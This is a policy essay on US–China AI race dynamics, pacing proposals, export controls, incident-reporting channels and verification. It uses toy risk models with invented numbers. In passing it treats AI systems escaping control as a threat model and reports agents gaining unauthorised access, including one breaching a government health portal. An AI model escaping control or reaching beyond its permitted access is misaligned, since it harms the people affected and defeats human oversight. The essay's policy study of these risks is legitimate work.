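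### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, the answer seems to be that a larger lead is always better. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become "a permanent cudgel" against any attempt to regulate the speed of development.

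Qian calls the arguments behind this attitude the "but China" bundle. Some concern inputs to AI, such as talent and electricity, and others concern outputs, such as commercial products, popular open-weight models and widespread use. People treat Chinese strength in any of these as a reason for the United States not to slow down, even when it does little for frontier capability. In Qian's view, people who argue this way mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. Benchmarks keep showing China months behind, but this does little to reassure them.

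In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he too asks what the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

This criticism fits many people who cite Amodei better than it fits Amodei himself. He wants pacing to begin now, and his rule sets a maximum delay for any lead without requiring a minimum lead. But "as large as possible" is a target nobody can reach, so a company or politician who dislikes a safety rule can always say that the lead is still too small. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown even though the United States is ahead: "whoever wins AI wins".

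Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that ordinary safety rules barely affect the race. If he is right, the size of the lead matters mainly for delays of several months.

### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a Western lab is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, and only the first system able to escape control matters. If the Western lab builds its system without delay, the per-system risk is 0.20. Each month of delay, spent on safety work, lowers that risk by 0.02. If the rival gets there first, its system brings a risk of 0.25. For a delay of d months:

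**risk = 0.20 − 0.02d, if d is 6 or less**

**risk = 0.25, if d is more than 6**

Delaying four months for safety work gives a risk of 0.12 and delaying six months gives 0.08, but delaying eight months lets the rival take the lead and gives 0.25. The best plan is to use the whole lead for safety work and delay no longer. Rushing makes poor use of the lead because a Western system built without delay is only five percentage points safer than the rival's, while six months of safety work would lower the risk by 12 points.

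The table shows what happens to the total risk, in percent, when the assumptions change one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Delay | Lead is exactly six months | Lead could be four, six or eight months | Rival's later system also counts | Another Western lab is one month behind and doesn't wait | Rival delays equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 months | 12 | 12 | 34 | 20 | 12 |
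| 6 months | 8 | 14 | 31 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 months | 25 | 18 | 28 | 20 | 4 |

If the three possible leads are equally likely, the best of these delays is four months instead of six. Uncertainty therefore justifies a delay shorter than the estimated lead, but it doesn't justify rushing. Even an eight-month delay, which would probably let the rival win, is slightly better than none.

A lab can also accept a higher risk of losing its lead in the early months of delay than in later ones. The first month of safety work is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead during that month is above about 29 percent. After four months, a fifth month is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 13 percent, because the lab would be giving up a much safer system if it lost the lead.

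If the rival's system is dangerous even when it arrives second, losing the lead no longer adds extra risk. The Western lab should therefore keep delaying as long as the safety work helps. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rival, so the West gains a lot by helping it build a safer system. If published Western methods cut the rival's risk from 25 to 15 percent, the total risk after a four-month delay would fall from 34 to 25 percent.

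These figures don't include misuse. Amodei also fears that authoritarian powers would misuse AI, and someone who shares that fear would accept less risk of losing the lead.

The calculation also assumes that delay improves safety. If companies spent the extra months on products, or if alignment research made no progress, the Western lab would gain nothing by waiting.

### When Western labs race each other

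A careful lab can't use a lead over China to delay if another Western lab is right behind it. In the example, the second Western lab overtakes after one month and builds its system with a risk of 20 percent. The leader can lower the total risk to 18 percent by waiting one month, but any longer delay has no effect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees commerce as the main source of the danger. A handful of companies are racing for market share and investors' money, which he calls "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

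Amodei's plan partly addresses this objection, because he also wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators. Limits on the rate of progress are harder to arrange. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

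The US government may not need to wait for the companies to agree. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to pace development, even at short notice, though preparation would make the scheme cheaper and more effective. In the worked example, a binding rule for all Western labs would restore the original choice, and a six-month delay would again cut the risk to 8 percent.

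### Whether China would slow down too

If the rival matches the Western delay month for month, the lead stays at six months and an eight-month delay lowers the risk to 4 percent. A four-month delay by the rival would also be enough, because the Western lab would then lose only four months of its lead.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they rely on following American ones. They would have fewer new methods to adopt and fewer strong models to distil. But a Chinese lab might see the slowdown as its best chance to get ahead.

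*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and observing a moratorium as a game between a leader and a laggard. A player who wins safely gets 1, and one who loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system, and it may exceed the value of winning.

A simplified version shows when a laggard would pause. Suppose the leader has already paused. If the laggard pauses too, it loses safely and gets 1 − W. If it races and wins, it has a chance q of losing control and paying C. It prefers to pause when

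**1 − W > (1 − q) − qC**

which simplifies to

**q × (1 + C) > W**

With q at 0.25 and C at 2, the left side is 0.75. The laggard would pause if the winner's advantage, W, were 0.5, but race if the winner took everything (W = 1). If C were above 3, the laggard would pause in both cases. A Chinese leader who agrees with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins" therefore has to fear losing control much more than one who expects a smaller advantage before a pause looks sensible.

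Taking away chips lowers the laggard's chance of winning, but it doesn't change this inequality, because a laggard that races and fails gets 1 − W, the same as if it had paused. In practice, racing costs money, so very poor odds could still discourage a laggard from racing.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an op-ed in The New Indian Express, uses a similar model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to criticise Amodei. One of the model's four outcomes is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The op-ed argues that Amodei expects this outcome and tries to prevent it with export controls, whereas in the model it ends when the laggard decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. Evidence about incidents might therefore do more than chip controls to make China cautious. According to the op-ed, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence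 to sharing such evidence with Beijing.

China has so far treated calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold it back. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

This suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks for a slowdown and a larger American lead in the same essay. Even an equal slowdown would preserve the present gap, so China would gain safety but give up the chance to catch up. The offer would be more attractive if it included something China wants, such as fewer restrictions on its companies.

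### What export controls do to safety

The safety case for export controls is that a longer lead leaves more time for caution. In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says that tighter controls could help avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race" in 2028. In the worked example, controls that lengthened the lead from six months to eight would let the Western lab wait two months longer and cut the risk from 8 to 4 percent.

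Chinese developers argue that labs with scarce computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. Graylin and colleagues report that several people Graylin met in Shanghai told him this. Testing an agent thoroughly means running it many times on long tasks, which takes chips that the lab could use for training. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. The same people said that if safety were a genuine American priority, the United States would let China have more computing power.

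Those who said that chip controls prevent safety testing at Chinese labs had an interest in saying so, because they also wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its restricted lists. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they might use extra chips to train larger models before running more tests. The claim about controls plausibly describes how a lab under pressure behaves, but nobody has measured how much testing the controls have prevented.

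The effect could still be large enough to matter. Suppose controls lengthen the lead to eight months, but raise the rival's risk from 0.25 to 0.30. If only the first system matters, the controls still halve the risk, because the rival never gets to be first. If both systems matter, the comparison is

**without controls: 1 − (0.92 × 0.75) = 31%**

**with controls: 1 − (0.96 × 0.70) ≈ 33%**

The controls would then make a catastrophe slightly more likely. They would break even if they raised the rival's risk only to about 0.28.

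Both calculations assume that the Western lab uses its longer lead to delay building its system. If it builds the system at once, the controls don't make that system safer, and the total risk when both systems matter rises from 40 to 44 percent. The safety argument for export controls therefore depends on a commitment to slow down, which the Trump administration has not made.

The controls appear to work, though imperfectly. Graylin judges that they are a real burden on Chinese labs, and that the labs still train frontier models largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. He expects further tightening to achieve less, because the labs have adapted to the chip shortage. He also expects it to do more damage to trust between the governments.

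On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls by restricting Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump met Xi three days after the US announcement.

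### What the US and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two meetings together led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks. The September meeting produced a plan for a channel to report AI incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

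According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

Both sides welcomed the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called them an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future discussions could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. On November 10, he said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

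The November meeting in Shenzhen produced much less than that. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi urged cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

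Trump was vague about what else he and Xi had discussed. He called at least minimal safety measures "a positive thing" (translated from the Czech) but said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the same summit, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

It is not publicly clear whether officials in the new dialogue held their own session in November. Neither government is known to have published a shared test, a list of reportable incidents or a starting date for the channel. The agreement on military decisions could stop a misaligned system from launching an attack without human approval, but it does not cover an agent that escapes during training.

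An incident channel would help more with that danger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

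That has already happened across other borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the channel might not have been used for the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage but was the clearest warning of 2026.

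Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits.

### What each side could verify

A promise to slow down means little if the other side can't check it. The New Indian Express op-ed compares the problem to nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, which they couldn't detect that way. Later treaties capped missiles that satellites could count, but satellites can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself.

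Some commitments would therefore be much easier to check than others:

| Commitment | What the other side could check |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Victims can reveal attacks on outsiders, but a lab can hide a failure on its own machines |
| Pass agreed tests before release | It can repeat the tests on published weights; with a closed model, it may be testing a filter |
| Limit the size of training runs | It can estimate a data centre's capacity, but not what the chips are computing |
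| Limit self-improvement | Very little without inspectors inside the lab |
| Keep people in military decisions | Very little before an attack |

Graylin and colleagues describe a modest first step, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, although they did not trust each other or expect to stop being adversaries. A similar arrangement for AI could give both governments common incident categories, a common reporting format and a shared set of tests whose results each would recognise. Several Chinese participants also volunteered support for an international safety-testing standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, though they doubted that Washington would keep its agreements.

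Shared tests could reduce the fear that drives the race by giving each side some evidence that the other was not skipping them. The tests would be easiest to check while Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and much harder to check if the proposed Chinese export rules kept the strongest models closed.

Checking a promise about unreleased models would require evaluators to work inside the labs, as Amodei proposes for Western companies. China and the United States are each unlikely to let the other's evaluators into labs such as DeepSeek and OpenAI. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators to run the shared tests and exchange their findings. But each government would still have to trust the other's evaluators, and China's data law could require official approval before a Chinese lab's results were sent abroad.
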